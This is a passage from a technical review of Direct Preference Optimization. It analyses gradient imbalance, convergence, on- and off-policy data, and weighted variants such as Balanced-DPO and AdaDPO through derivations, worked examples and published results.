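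The contrast with PPO depends on the reference model giving some responses zero probability. If it gives every response some probability, as a softmax with finite logits always does, the two sets of policies are the same. The implicit reward of any policy that minimises the DPO loss also minimises the reward model's loss, and perfect optimisation of that reward recovers the same policy. The data do not constrain the reward model's score for an unseen response either. Any practical advantage of PPO must therefore come from how the reward model generalises and how training proceeds, including the KL penalty on responses that the policy samples.

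Ma and colleagues reply by analysing training steps rather than minimisers. Their model has one softmax over whole responses and nearly orthogonal logit gradients of equal length, so each step changes a response's probability by a multiple of that probability. An unseen response that starts with zero probability therefore keeps zero probability (Theorem 6), and gradient descent from the reference model would never reach Xu and colleagues' example policy, even though that policy minimises the loss. We can conclude little about real models from either result, because no response in a real model starts with a probability of exactly zero.

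Their Theorem 7 compares DPO with a loss that is balanced with respect to probabilities. For an unseen response $i$, the changes per pass through the data are

$$\Delta P_i = -\gamma P_i \sum_j w_j P_j \;\text{ (DPO)}, \qquad \Delta P_i \approx -\gamma P_i \sum_j w_j P_j^2 \;\text{ (balanced)}$$

where $w_j$ is positive for responses that win more often than the model's probabilities imply. The theorem states that

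$$\sum_j w_j P_j^2 < \bar{P} \sum_j w_j P_j$$

with $\bar{P}$ the average probability, which puts the two sums on the same scale. Unseen responses then do better under the balanced loss than under DPO. This contradicts the paper's own introduction, which blames gradient imbalance for the overrating of unseen responses.

The result requires a response's actual win rate to be independent of the win rate implied by the model's probabilities. Ma and colleagues assume nearly the opposite in their Theorem 4, which covers noisy data: better responses are also more probable. If the two rates are related, the inequality can reverse. Suppose the model gives two responses probabilities of 0.06 and 0.04, which implies that the first wins 60 per cent of the time, but judges prefer it 90 per cent of the time. The left side is then 0.0006 and the right side 0.0003. The calculation also omits the reference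 model, which is justified only if that model gives all responses the same probability.

Even where Theorem 7 holds, it doesn't refute Xu and colleagues' criticism of DPO. Under independence, responses with high probability under the model win less often than the model implies, so $\sum_j w_j P_j$ is negative and DPO raises the probability of every unseen response. The theorem establishes only that a balanced loss would raise it more.

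The experiments are also compatible. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on eight prompts and eight responses. They fixed the best response to each prompt in advance, and their training data covered few of the prompt-response pairs. DPO raised the probability of some unseen responses, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model overrated unseen responses too, but PPO's KL penalty limited the effect of these errors. Ma and colleagues used 20 prompts and 20 responses and hid up to 40 per cent of the combinations from training. They saw no obvious problem, and DPO's average reward was 4.28 with nothing hidden and 4.71 with 40 per cent hidden. But in their data, quality declined smoothly with distance from the best response, so a network could estimate the quality of a hidden response from its neighbours.

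A third prediction of Kim and colleagues' theorem is that a gradient step leaves the probabilities of unseen responses unchanged. This can't be exactly right when the seen responses gain or lose probability overall. In their test with a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses barely changed, but an unseen response similar in meaning to the preferred one became noticeably more likely.

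## How does the imbalance shape a whole training run?

Over a whole run, the pair weight and the coverage of the data matter more than the ratio between the two derivatives. When β is small, the weight fades slowly, so DPO keeps pushing two responses apart long after it has ranked them correctly. Many policies reach nearly the same loss, and the path of training determines which one a run ends with. In most of the experiments critics cite, a larger derivative on the rejected side accompanies bad results, but nobody varied that derivative independently.

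### Where a run starts

Feng and colleagues drew the gradient of the loss as a field of arrows over a plane, with $P_w$ on the horizontal axis and $P_l$ on the vertical one. In the top left corner, where the model favours the rejected response, training raises $P_w$ quickly and barely changes $P_l$. Along the bottom, where $P_l$ is small, training lowers $P_l$ quickly and barely changes $P_w$. In the top right, where both are large, the arrows are short, and Feng and colleagues suggest that a run may struggle to leave a saddle point. They also attribute DPO's poor results after poor supervised fine-tuning to this pattern, because such a model starts in the bottom left or the top right, where training does little to raise $P_w$.

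The paths in this plane have an exact solution. If training adjusted the two probabilities directly, $P_w$ would rise at the speed $\beta\sigma(-m)/P_w$ and $P_l$ would fall at the speed $\beta\sigma(-m)/P_l$, so that

$$P_w\frac{dP_w}{dt} + P_l\frac{dP_l}{dt} = 0, \qquad P_w^2 + P_l^2 = \text{constant}$$

Every path is an arc of a circle around the origin and ends where $P_l = 0$. A run that starts with both probabilities at 0.1 can never lift the preferred response above 0.14. If training adjusts the logits of one softmax over whole responses instead, the same start leads towards $P_w = 1$, and the first moves differ as well:

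| Start | First move in the plane | First move with one softmax | Final P_w in the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_w = 0.1, P_l = 0.8 | Preferred 8 times faster | Rejected 1.4 times faster | 0.81 |
| P_w = 0.8, P_l = 0.1 | Rejected 8 times faster | Preferred 1.4 times faster | 0.81 |
| P_w = 0.1, P_l = 0.1 | Equal | Equal | 0.14 |

The map has other problems. No run can start in the top right corner, because two responses to one prompt can't both have a probability near 1. The map also has no saddle point, because the derivative with respect to $P_w$ is never zero while $P_l$ is positive. Whole responses of ordinary length have probabilities like $10^{-60}$, so every real pair is in the bottom left corner, however good the fine-tuning was. Finally, the map leaves out the reference model. When it is included, every run starts at $x_w = x_l = 1$ in Feng and colleagues' coordinates, where the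 two derivatives are equal.

Fine-tuning does affect DPO, but the better-supported explanation is that fine-tuning on preferred responses shrinks their residuals and so shortens their parameter gradient, $g_w$. Feng and colleagues ran no experiments. *Rethinking DPO* (2025), which introduced the variant Bounded-DPO, plots a similar loss surface and reports that a real language model drifts towards low probabilities for rejected responses, a result that either explanation would predict.

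### How slowly the push fades

Let $r$ be the ratio $P_l/P_w$ divided by its value under the reference model. It starts at 1 and falls as training separates the pair. The pair weight is then

$$\sigma(-m) = \frac{r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}$$

A small exponent flattens this function:

| Fall in P_l/P_w | Weight at β = 0.01 | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
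| Thousandfold | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Millionfold | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.001 |
| Trillionfold | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.000001 |

At β = 0.1, if the ratio falls by a factor of a million, the weight is still 0.20, two fifths of its initial value. Values of β in this range are common. For example, Chen and colleagues searched from 0.005 to 0.1 in their experiments for *AdaDPO*.

The weight multiplies both parameter gradients, so slow fading doesn't favour either response, but it lets an existing inequality between $g_w$ and $g_l$ affect training for longer. In the earlier example, the gradients have squared lengths of 1 and 4 and an inner product of 1.5, so the preferred response loses 0.5 units of log-probability for every 2 units the gap grows. If these gradients stay fixed, then by the time the weight has dropped to 0.01, the preferred response has become about 10 times less likely at β = 0.5, but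 nearly 100,000 times less likely at β = 0.1.

With fixed gradients one can also work out how long this takes. The margin grows at the rate $k\,\sigma(-m)$, where $k$ is $\beta^2\|g_w - g_l\|^2$, and the solution is

$$m + e^m = 1 + kt$$

Reaching a margin of 2 takes 8.4 units of $kt$, reaching 4 takes 58, and reaching 6 takes 408, so each further 2 units take about six times as long as all the training before them. At β = 0.1, though, 2 units of margin multiply $P_w/P_l$ by 485 million, and most of the damage to a preferred response can happen before the slowdown begins. Adam also weakens the slowdown, because its rescaling keeps the steps nearly the same length when all the pair weights shrink slowly together.

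Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured the fading on held-out pairs over the first 4,500 training examples. The table gives the fall in the average weight under plain DPO, with the change in the rejected responses' log-probability on HH-RLHF beside it:

| Model | Fall in weight, HH-RLHF | Fall in weight, UltraFeedback | Change in log P_l, HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 43.5% | 63.0% | −26.35 |
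| Qwen-0.5B | 46.9% | 67.6% | −30.47 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 16.2% | 21.2% | −10.45 |
| LLaMA-7B | 3.7% | 5.0% | −0.88 |

The averages started at 0.5 and had fallen to between 0.16 and 0.48. On HH-RLHF, the preferred responses' log-probability fell by 11.90 for Pythia-410M but by only 0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it rose by 1.13 for LLaMA-7B. All these runs used the same loss, so a property of the loss formula can't explain the differences by itself.

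Mouiche and Bahi worry about the opposite problem, that the weight shrinks too soon and the gradient on the preferred response shrinks with it. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a paper on video generation, reports a similar problem. When β is large, what it calls the DPO gradient ratio starts higher but soon drops to near zero, and training stalls. Both complaints can be right, since β determines how long the gradient lasts, but neither concerns how the gradient is split between the two responses.

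### What "biased convergence" can mean

Critics say that the imbalance makes DPO converge to a biased result. Whether that is possible depends on how many policies minimise the loss.

For a pair that always carries the same label, the loss is $\log(1 + r^\beta)$. If $P_w$ is held at any positive value while $P_l$ goes to zero, the loss also goes to zero. This limit is the same whether $P_w$ is 0.9 or $10^{-100}$, so the final value of $P_w$ depends on the path training takes.

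Noisy labels remove part of this freedom. If judges prefer $y_w$ a fraction $q$ of the time, the average loss is lowest at

$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With $q = 0.75$, β = 0.1 and a reference model that treats the two responses equally, the best ratio $P_w/P_l$ is $3^{10}$, or 59,049. The gradient now reverses if training pushes the ratio past this value. But the data still determine only the ratio of the two probabilities. *C2-DPO* (2025) describes this as two unknowns with one constraint, and notes that both probabilities can shrink towards zero without changing the loss.

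Comparing more pairs of responses supplies the missing constraints. Suppose there are only three responses, the reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. Judges prefer A to B and B to C 75 per cent of the time, and A to C 90 per cent of the time. The optimal probabilities of A, B and C are then in the ratio 9 : 3 : 1, and since they add up to one, they are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. If the data include only comparisons of A with B, then 0.75, 0.25 and 0 are optimal, but so are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96.

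*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that the DPO loss has exactly one optimal policy when the sampling and the reference model both give every response a nonzero probability and the data supply a preference probability for each pair. The proof assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to the responses, which makes the loss convex in the logits. Under these conditions, the imbalance can change the course and speed of training, but not the policy it converges to.

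The optimum can still be bad because of bias from the data. When judges' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, the optimum depends on which pairs the dataset contains, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that DPO and RLHF may then converge to very different policies.

Real training is much closer to the case with too few constraints, because a dataset has perhaps 60,000 pairs, most with a single label, and nearly all possible responses are missing. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (2025) calls this lack of constraints "likelihood underdetermination" and traces it to an oversimplified regulariser, the part of the objective that should determine absolute probabilities. Restoring the full regulariser would determine them, but it requires a sum over all responses, so the paper uses an approximation.

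### A path to a bad optimum

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses training in a simplified model that has one adjustable logit per word and chooses each word independently of its position and of the other words. The paper proves that training this model with DPO on one pair steadily lowers an upper bound on the preferred response's probability. The lost probability goes to responses made up only of the words that most distinguish the preferred response from the rejected one.

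For an example, take a vocabulary of four words, responses of three words, and a preference for "film was good" over "film was bad". The shared words cancel, so each step raises the logit of "good" and lowers that of "bad" by the same amount:

| P_w/P_l | "film was good" | "good good good" | Pair weight at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.088 | 0.47 |
| 55 | 0.009 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
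| 403 | 0.002 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

The preferred response's probability peaks when it is four times that of the rejected response. At that point the pair weight has barely changed, and training continues towards "good good good". The two parameter gradients start at equal length. As "good" becomes dominant, their squared lengths approach 6 for the preferred response and 12 for the rejected one, and their inner product approaches 8. In this example, training itself therefore creates the condition under which the preferred response's probability falls.

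Stopping early would help with near-identical pairs, but according to the paper, a run short enough to protect them will underfit pairs whose responses are more distinct.

### A simulation with a fixed optimum

Ma and colleagues support their claim of biased convergence with a simulation of 100 responses, numbered 0 to 99. The model's probabilities and the responses' quality each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, but the two curves have different centres (45 and 55, 30 and 70, or 48 and 52). Judges choose between two responses with probabilities proportional to the responses' quality. The simulation draws the pairs either uniformly from all 100 responses or from the model's distribution.

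For each response, the simulation computes $w_i$, the net push on its logit under DPO, and $w_iP_i$, the approximate push under a loss that is balanced with respect to probability. With uniform sampling, $w_i$ is largest outside the interval between the two centres, sometimes far outside, while $w_iP_i$ is largest closer in. When the pairs come from the model itself, the two curves look similar. Ma and colleagues conclude that DPO is biased when the data differ from the model's own output.

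But the curves show pushes on logits, and under DPO a response's probability changes by $P_i$ times a quantity that depends on $w_i$. When the model's curve is centred on 48, response 95 has a probability of about 6 in 10 million, so even a strong push changes that probability very little in one step. Concentration also has a drawback, because multiplying the push by $P_i$ weakens it most where the model has most to learn. With centres at 30 and 70, for example, the best response is number 70, but the model gives it 33 times less probability than number 60.

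The simulation also covers only a single step from a given starting point, not a training run. If it had continued, the uniform case would have met the conditions for a unique optimum, because every pair is possible and the labels are noisy. DPO's pushes all fall to zero once the model's probabilities match the quality curve, so a DPO run in this setting would reach that optimum, though perhaps indirectly.

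Ma and colleagues add a theorem that they take to mean DPO suffers more from bad labels. It compares how much variance small random label errors add to each loss's pushes, once both sets of pushes are on a common scale. According to the theorem, the errors add at least as much variance to the balanced loss's pushes as to DPO's. They treat larger variance as a sign of better concentration, but variance from label errors is noise, so if the theorem counts against either loss, it counts against the balanced one.

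### The ten-response experiment

Yan and colleagues followed training to the end in a model with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. A three-layer network takes the prompt and gives a probability for each response. Responses 1 to 4 are preferred, each being the best answer to one prompt, responses 5 to 8 are rejected, and responses 9 and 10 never appear in the data. In the main run, each of the first eight responses starts with a probability of 0.12. DPO then trains the network for 500 passes through the data.

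Early in training, the preferred responses become more likely and the rejected ones less likely. Later, the preferred responses also become less likely, while the two unseen responses become more likely. Over the same period, the derivative with respect to $P_l$ rises sharply and the derivative with respect to $P_w$ shrinks. Yan and colleagues present this growing imbalance as the cause of the preferred responses' decline.

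The growing derivative coincides with the decline in the preferred responses' probability but doesn't explain it. If each prompt had its own set of freely adjustable logits, the derivatives with respect to probability would behave in the same way, yet the preferred response would never become less likely, because every step would raise its logit and lower only those of rejected responses. The decline must come from the layers that the prompts and responses share. The experiment does show that DPO can eventually damage preferred responses in a small network.

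Yan and colleagues then varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to represent on-policy responses and 0.02 to represent off-policy ones. When the preferred and rejected responses were both on-policy, the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen responses gained little. The other three combinations did worse. The researchers attribute this to the rejected response taking longer to vanish when it starts with a higher probability, which delays the harmful phase.

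Lowering the starting probabilities of the first eight responses also raises the total probability of the two unseen ones, because all ten must add up to one. The unseen responses share 0.04 when the first eight start at 0.12 each, and 0.84 when the first eight start at 0.02 each. An off-policy run in this model therefore begins with most of the probability on responses that are not in the data.

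### On-policy and off-policy data in language models

Yan and colleagues tested the same four combinations on Baichuan2 models. For the on-policy pairs, the 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem from MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst using the standard solution as a reference. That left 5,826 pairs. Off-policy preferred responses were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected responses came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. They also trained the 13-billion-parameter model on these pairs. Each run made one pass through the data at β = 0.1.

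GPT-4 graded the trained models on 2,000 MATH problems and on 1,072 from SuperCLUE-Math, which played no part in training. The table gives the percentage of answers with full marks:

| Preferred / rejected responses | 13B, MATH | 13B, SuperCLUE | 33B, MATH | 33B, SuperCLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| On-policy / on-policy | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Dataset / on-policy | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
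| On-policy / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Dataset / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

The separate scores are more reliable than the paper's combined averages, which weight the two tests by size for the larger model but seem to swap the weights for the smaller one.

On-policy pairs were clearly best for the 13B model, and off-policy pairs often made it worse. The pattern was weaker for the 33B model. All four kinds of data improved its MATH score, but the gains were too close to rank with 2,000 problems. On SuperCLUE, the fully off-policy run matched the fully on-policy one, while the two mixed runs did worse. The 33B results don't support Yan and colleagues' conclusion that any off-policy data weakens DPO.

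They explain the ranking by how fast the rejected responses lose probability. Their own measurements allow a test of this. The changes in average log-probability per token were:

| Preferred / rejected responses | 13B, preferred | 13B, rejected | 33B, preferred | 33B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy / on-policy | −0.050 | −0.059 | −0.003 | −0.004 |
| Dataset / on-policy | +0.051 | −0.306 | +0.158 | −0.073 |
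| On-policy / Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | +0.002 | −0.313 |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | +0.057 | −0.078 |

The likelihood of rejected responses did fall least in the on-policy runs, which scored best, but the explanation doesn't hold for the other runs. The 13B model did worst on both tests with the data that lowered this likelihood least of the three. For the 33B model, the likelihood fell by nearly the same amount in the two runs with dataset solutions, but the model scored 72.2 on SuperCLUE in one and 80.2 in the other.

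The preferred responses lost probability (likelihood displacement) only in the on-policy runs, which gave the best results. In the runs with the worst results, the preferred responses became more likely. The on-policy changes were also tiny for the 33B model. If both responses are 300 tokens long, the margin grew by only about 0.03, and the pair weight stayed close to 0.5.

The four kinds of data differ in more than their source. Dataset solutions are written in a different style, Qwen's mistakes may be easier to distinguish from correct solutions, and GPT-4 both chose the on-policy pairs and graded the results. These runs show that the choice of data can decide whether DPO helps or harms a model, but they don't isolate the effect of the gradient imbalance, because no run varied it separately from the data.

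### Better samples, same loss

Kim and colleagues studied the influence of data more directly, starting with a model in which everything has a formula. The response to an input $x$ is a number drawn from a bell curve with mean $w^\top x$ and standard deviation σ, and its reward is minus its squared distance from the correct answer, $w^{*\top}x$. Each round draws new pairs, minimises the DPO loss exactly, and makes the result the next reference model. After $t$ rounds,

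$$w_t - w^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta + 2t\sigma_0^2}\,(w_0 - w^*)$$

With β = 0.1 and $\sigma_0 = 1$, one round removes 95 per cent of the error and ten rounds remove 99.5 per cent. The spread of the responses also shrinks, so the model converges to the correct answer, even though its loss has the same unequal derivatives with respect to probability as any other DPO loss. The result assumes that the data cover every response, which makes the optimum unique.

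In the same model, Kim and colleagues compared ordinary sampling with taking the best of $K$ responses and pairing it with another random one. When the policy is far from the target, the second method makes the loss more sharply curved and raises the upper bound on gradient size. Both changes should speed up learning, though a higher bound doesn't guarantee larger gradients. When the policy is close to the target, the loss is less curved than with ordinary sampling, so the method helps mainly in early rounds.

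They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on UltraFeedback in three runs. The first used the original pairs. The second replaced the preferred responses with the model's own samples that a reward model scored highest. The third continued from the second with fresh samples. The second model beat the first in 52.7 per cent of comparisons, and the third beat the second in 52.1 per cent and the first in 58.6 per cent. The gains from one stage to the next are small, and the third model had more training, but all three runs used the same loss function.

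Sampling from the model isn't always enough, as Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments showed.

### Reward models and PPO

Yan and colleagues also compared DPO with training a separate reward model. When both models started from Baichuan2-33B and trained on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose steadily while DPO's fluctuated. When both trained on MATH, DPO ranked every training pair correctly in the second pass, with a very small loss, which the researchers regard as overfitting.

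The fluctuation is the most direct evidence of instability in the paper, but it doesn't show what causes the instability. One possible cause is how each method computes rewards. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over every token of a response, so small changes in the network can add up to large changes in the margin, whereas a reward model produces one number. The comparison also didn't include a DPO run with the imbalance removed.

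The second comparison used PPO on Chinese poems and slogans, which suit automatic scoring because the poems follow strict rules about form, rhyme and tone. Higher scores are better:

| Measure | Before | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems: number of rows | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Poems: words per row | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Poems: rhyme | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Poems: tone pattern | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
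| Poems: title | 0.51 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Slogans: word count | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Slogans: content | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

DPO improved all seven measures, and PPO did better than DPO on six of them. Yan and colleagues attribute PPO's lead largely to the fact that it avoids the problems they derive for DPO. But PPO's fresh samples, separate reward model or KL penalty could also produce a lead of this size.

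### What happened when researchers reduced the imbalance

To show that the imbalance causes instability, an experiment has to change the imbalance and keep the rest of the training the same. The closest attempts scale up the preferred response's gradient to bring the two derivatives with respect to probability closer to equal. If their inequality destabilised DPO, this scaling should make training smoother.

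In practice, correcting the imbalance made training less stable. Ma and colleagues found that full balance often makes the gradient too large for stable training, so they used the logarithm of $P_w/P_l$ and clipped it. Even then, the version that corrects pairs in both directions had sudden jumps in validation loss, from which it recovered on synthetic data but not on real data. In *AdaDPO*, Chen and colleagues capped the ratio between the two coefficients. Training became unstable when the cap exceeded 5, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following, fell from 44.2 per cent with a cap of 2 to 34.9 per cent with a cap of 10.

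These results count against the simple account that DPO is unstable because its derivatives with respect to probability are unequal, and that making them equal would fix it. They don't rule out that the imbalance is harmful, because the correction also lengthens the steps on some pairs, and long steps can destabilise any loss.

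## What happens when the two responses are given different weights?

Several research groups have improved on DPO by giving the preferred response somewhat more weight than the rejected one. Most of the gains are small, and the larger ones came with other changes to the training. The extra weight acts like a mild supervised loss on the preferred response. The weights that work best are far too small to equalise the derivatives of the loss with respect to the two responses' probabilities, and larger weights tend to give worse results.

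### Extra weight as a supervised term

Suppose a method multiplies the preferred response's gradient by λ. The direction of the update can then be split in two:

$$\lambda g_w - g_l = (g_w - g_l) + (\lambda - 1)\,g_w$$

The first part is the DPO direction, and the second is the direction of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred response. The pair weight multiplies both, so the method is DPO plus a supervised term of strength $\beta(\lambda-1)\,\sigma(-m)$. With β = 0.1 and λ = 2, this strength is 0.05 at the start and 0.012 at a margin of 2. An NLL term with a constant weight pushes in the same direction but doesn't shrink as the margin grows. If λ is below 1, the second part changes sign and pushes the probability of the preferred response down.

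A method can apply λ to the gradient alone or put it inside the margin. Inside the margin, it also changes the pair weight:

$$m_\lambda = \beta\,(\lambda G_w - G_l)$$

Here $G_w$ and $G_l$ are the gains of the preferred and rejected responses over the reference model. With β = 0.1, λ = 2, $G_w$ = −20 and $G_l$ = −40, DPO's margin is 2 and its pair weight has fallen to 0.12. The weighted margin is 0, so the pair still has a weight of 0.5. The weighted loss depends on how far the preferred response's gain has fallen as well as on the gap between the two gains.

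Weighting the two responses differently departs from DPO's derivation, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels only if both implicit rewards have the same coefficient. With unequal coefficients, a multiple of $\log Z(x)$ remains, and these methods leave it out because nobody can compute it.

Flex-DPO, which Yan and colleagues propose, is the simplest case. It gives the two responses separate constants, $\beta^+$ and $\beta^-$:

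$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta^+ G_w - \beta^- G_l\right)$$

They held $\beta^+$ at 0.1 and lowered $\beta^-$. On the poem-writing task, performance peaked at a $\beta^-$ of about 0.08 and declined at lower values. They conjecture that a very low $\beta^-$ makes DPO behave like supervised fine-tuning. The decomposition supports this, because only the supervised term is left at $\beta^- = 0$.

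Lowering $\beta^-$ can strengthen the push against the rejected response. If $G_w = 0$ and $G_l = -25$, the coefficient on $g_l$ is 0.0076 at $\beta^- = 0.1$ and 0.0095 at $\beta^- = 0.08$. The smaller $\beta^-$ also shrinks the margin, which raises the pair weight enough to outweigh the reduction in $\beta^-$.

The gains on mathematics were slight. With $\beta^- = 0.08$, the 33-billion-parameter model got full marks on 30.1 per cent of the 2,000 MATH problems, against 29.9 per cent for DPO, a difference of four problems. On SuperCLUE-Math it scored 81.2 per cent, against 80.2 per cent for DPO. Yan and colleagues report that a $\beta^-$ of 0.01, which gives the preferred response ten times the weight of the rejected one, also beats DPO on mathematics, but they give no figures for it.

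### Weights set by the two probabilities

Exact balance with respect to probability would require λ to equal $P_w/P_l$. Ma and colleagues use a much milder rule:

$$\lambda = 1 + \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{P_w}{P_l}\right)$$

The clip keeps the logarithm within set limits. In the language-model runs, the upper limit is 0.3, so λ never exceeds 1.3. An asymmetric version never lets λ fall below 1, while a symmetric one lets it fall to 0.77. The log-probabilities of whole responses often differ by tens of units, so λ will nearly always be at one of its limits, depending on which response is likelier.

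The first variant, Naive Balanced DPO, changes the loss's gradient but not its value. It adds the extra weight to the margin and subtracts an equal amount inside a stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as constant when the gradient is computed. The update is then exactly the weighted direction above. A second variant omits the subtraction, so λ also changes the margin.

The main method, Balanced-DPO, gives the two responses weights that add up to 1:

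$$m_B = \beta\left[\lambda_w G_w - (1-\lambda_w)\,G_l\right], \qquad \lambda_w = \frac{\log P_l}{\log P_w + \log P_l}$$

Both logarithms are negative, so the more likely response gets the larger weight. The ratio of the weights is $\log P_l/\log P_w$, which is only 1.05 for log-probabilities of −247 and −259. At the start of training, the weighting changes the ratio of the two derivatives with respect to probability from 6.1 millionths to 6.4 millionths. Balanced-DPO therefore removes almost none of the imbalance.

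The weighting is more like a correction for length. If the two responses have the same average log-probability per token, the ratio of their weights is $L_l/L_w$, the same as in SimPO.

Ma and colleagues tested all five variants on their synthetic task with 20 prompts and 20 responses, and on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety comparisons. The synthetic columns give the average reward, and the last column gives the safety rate:

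| Method | None hidden | 20% hidden | 40% hidden | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.28 | 3.98 | 4.71 | 68.2% |
| Naive, asymmetric | 4.56 | 4.46 | 5.02 | 77.7% |
| Naive, symmetric | 5.40 | 5.30 | 6.15 | 67.6% |
| Second version, asymmetric | 3.79 | 4.05 | 4.04 | 77.5% |
| Second version, symmetric | 4.45 | 4.24 | 4.82 | 67.6% |
| Balanced-DPO | 4.45 | 4.40 | 4.68 | 86.2% |

The best variant differed between the two tests. The symmetric naive version was best by a wide margin on synthetic data but did no better than DPO on SafeRLHF. The two symmetric versions have identical SafeRLHF results on all three reported measures, although their losses differ, so one of the rows may be a mistake.

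On the HH data, Balanced-DPO raised the safety rate from 78.3 to 81.9 per cent, while the helpfulness score hardly changed (1.38 to 1.45).

The 18-point gain on SafeRLHF is large, but the comparison is confounded by a change in the effective β. When $\lambda_w$ is one half, the margin is $\frac{\beta}{2}(G_w - G_l)$, so Balanced-DPO is simply DPO with β halved. Most pairs should be close to this case because the weights differ so little. A smaller β makes the pair weight shrink more slowly. Once $P_l/P_w$ has fallen a millionfold, the pair weight is 0.33 at β = 0.05, compared with 0.20 at β = 0.1. Ma and colleagues report no DPO run with half the β to control for this.

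The asymmetric naive variant is better evidence because it leaves both β and the value of the loss unchanged. It raised the safety rate from 68.2 to 77.7 per cent. The symmetric variant produced no gain. It adds the same weight when the preferred response is more likely than the rejected one, but removes weight when the preferred response is less likely. This suggests that the gain came from the supervised push rather than from balance itself. Training with λ fixed at 1.3 for every pair would test this interpretation.

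*AdaDPO* aims for exact balance. Chen and colleagues keep β for the rejected response and give the preferred one the coefficient

$$\beta_w = \beta \cdot \text{sg}\left(\frac{P_w\,P_l^{\text{ref}}}{P_l\,P_w^{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

where sg marks a stop-gradient. The ratio is 1 at the start, so the first step is the same as DPO's. By the time DPO with β = 0.1 has reached a margin of 2, the ratio is 485 million. The version in their main experiments therefore compares average gains per token and caps the result at 2:

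$$\frac{\beta_w}{\beta} = \min\left(2,\; e^{\,G_w/L_w - G_l/L_l}\right)$$

For two 200-token responses with gains of −5 and −25, this gives 1.11. The gains would have to differ by 139 to reach the cap.

Chen and colleagues also tried leaving the reference model out of the ratio, and report essentially identical results. The ratios with and without the reference model can give the same pair quite different weights, so if the choice makes no difference, the benefit probably doesn't come from cancelling one particular ratio of derivatives.

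They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, using four learning rates and four values of β. GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers. The table shows the best of the 16 settings for each method:

| Test | Before training | DPO | AdaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 28.5% | 46.4% | 48.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 28.8% | 44.5% | 46.1% |
| Arena-Hard, win rate | 26.3% | 42.9% | 41.5% |
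| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.58 | 8.01 | 8.03 |

Chen and colleagues reasonably treat DPO's 1.4-point lead on Arena-Hard as statistical noise. AdaDPO's 1.6-point lead in raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 should also count as noise, since it is smaller than the reported error of 1.8 points.

The whole grid gives somewhat stronger evidence. AdaDPO had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 of the 16 settings. If the comparisons were independent, a lead in at least 13 would occur by chance about 1 per cent of the time, but they share a base model, training data and test questions. AdaDPO had the higher raw win rate in only 9 settings.

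AdaDPO also gave shorter answers in 12 settings, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that DPO's imbalance causes verbosity. But the version they tested includes response length in its weights, and that alone could explain the shorter answers.

Chen and colleagues' training curves also need to be read with care. They describe the share of pairs whose rewards are in the right order as unaffected by scale, but this is true only when both rewards are multiplied by the same factor, and AdaDPO multiplies only one. With gains of −5 and −6, for example, multiplying the −5 by 1.3 gives −6.5, which reverses the order. They call the experiments preliminary in their ICML abstract.

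### Updates that no longer minimise the loss

A stop-gradient weight can change the point where training converges. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their first variant can't converge to a local minimum of its own loss. The size of this shift is easy to calculate when labels are noisy.

Suppose that judges prefer A to B a fraction $q$ of the time, and that the reference model gives both the same probability. Write $k$ for $P_A/P_B$, and $m$ for the margin of A over B. Under exact balance, with the value of the loss left unchanged, a win for A moves the parameters along $k g_A - g_B$ and a win for B moves them along $g_B/k - g_A$. The average update is

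$$\beta\left[q\,\sigma(-m)\,k - (1-q)\,\sigma(m)\right]\left(g_A - \frac{g_B}{k}\right)$$

With $q = 0.75$ and β = 0.1, DPO settles where A is 59,049 times as likely as B. The balanced update is zero only at $k = 0.295$, and that point is unstable. Training makes A more likely relative to B without limit if A starts above that point, but favours B if A starts below it, even though three quarters of the judgements preferred A. This happens because a judgement that agrees with the model's current ranking produces a larger update than one that contradicts it.

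Clipping makes the problem much milder. With a limit of 1.3, the symmetric variant has a stable stopping point, but the ratio there is 14 times the ratio under DPO. The model behaves as if 80 per cent of the judgements, rather than 75, had favoured A. In the asymmetric variant, there is still a supervised push along $g_A$ at the point where DPO would stop.

The problem disappears if each response keeps the same weight whether it wins or loses. With weights $a_A$ and $a_B$, and the ordinary pair weight, the average update becomes

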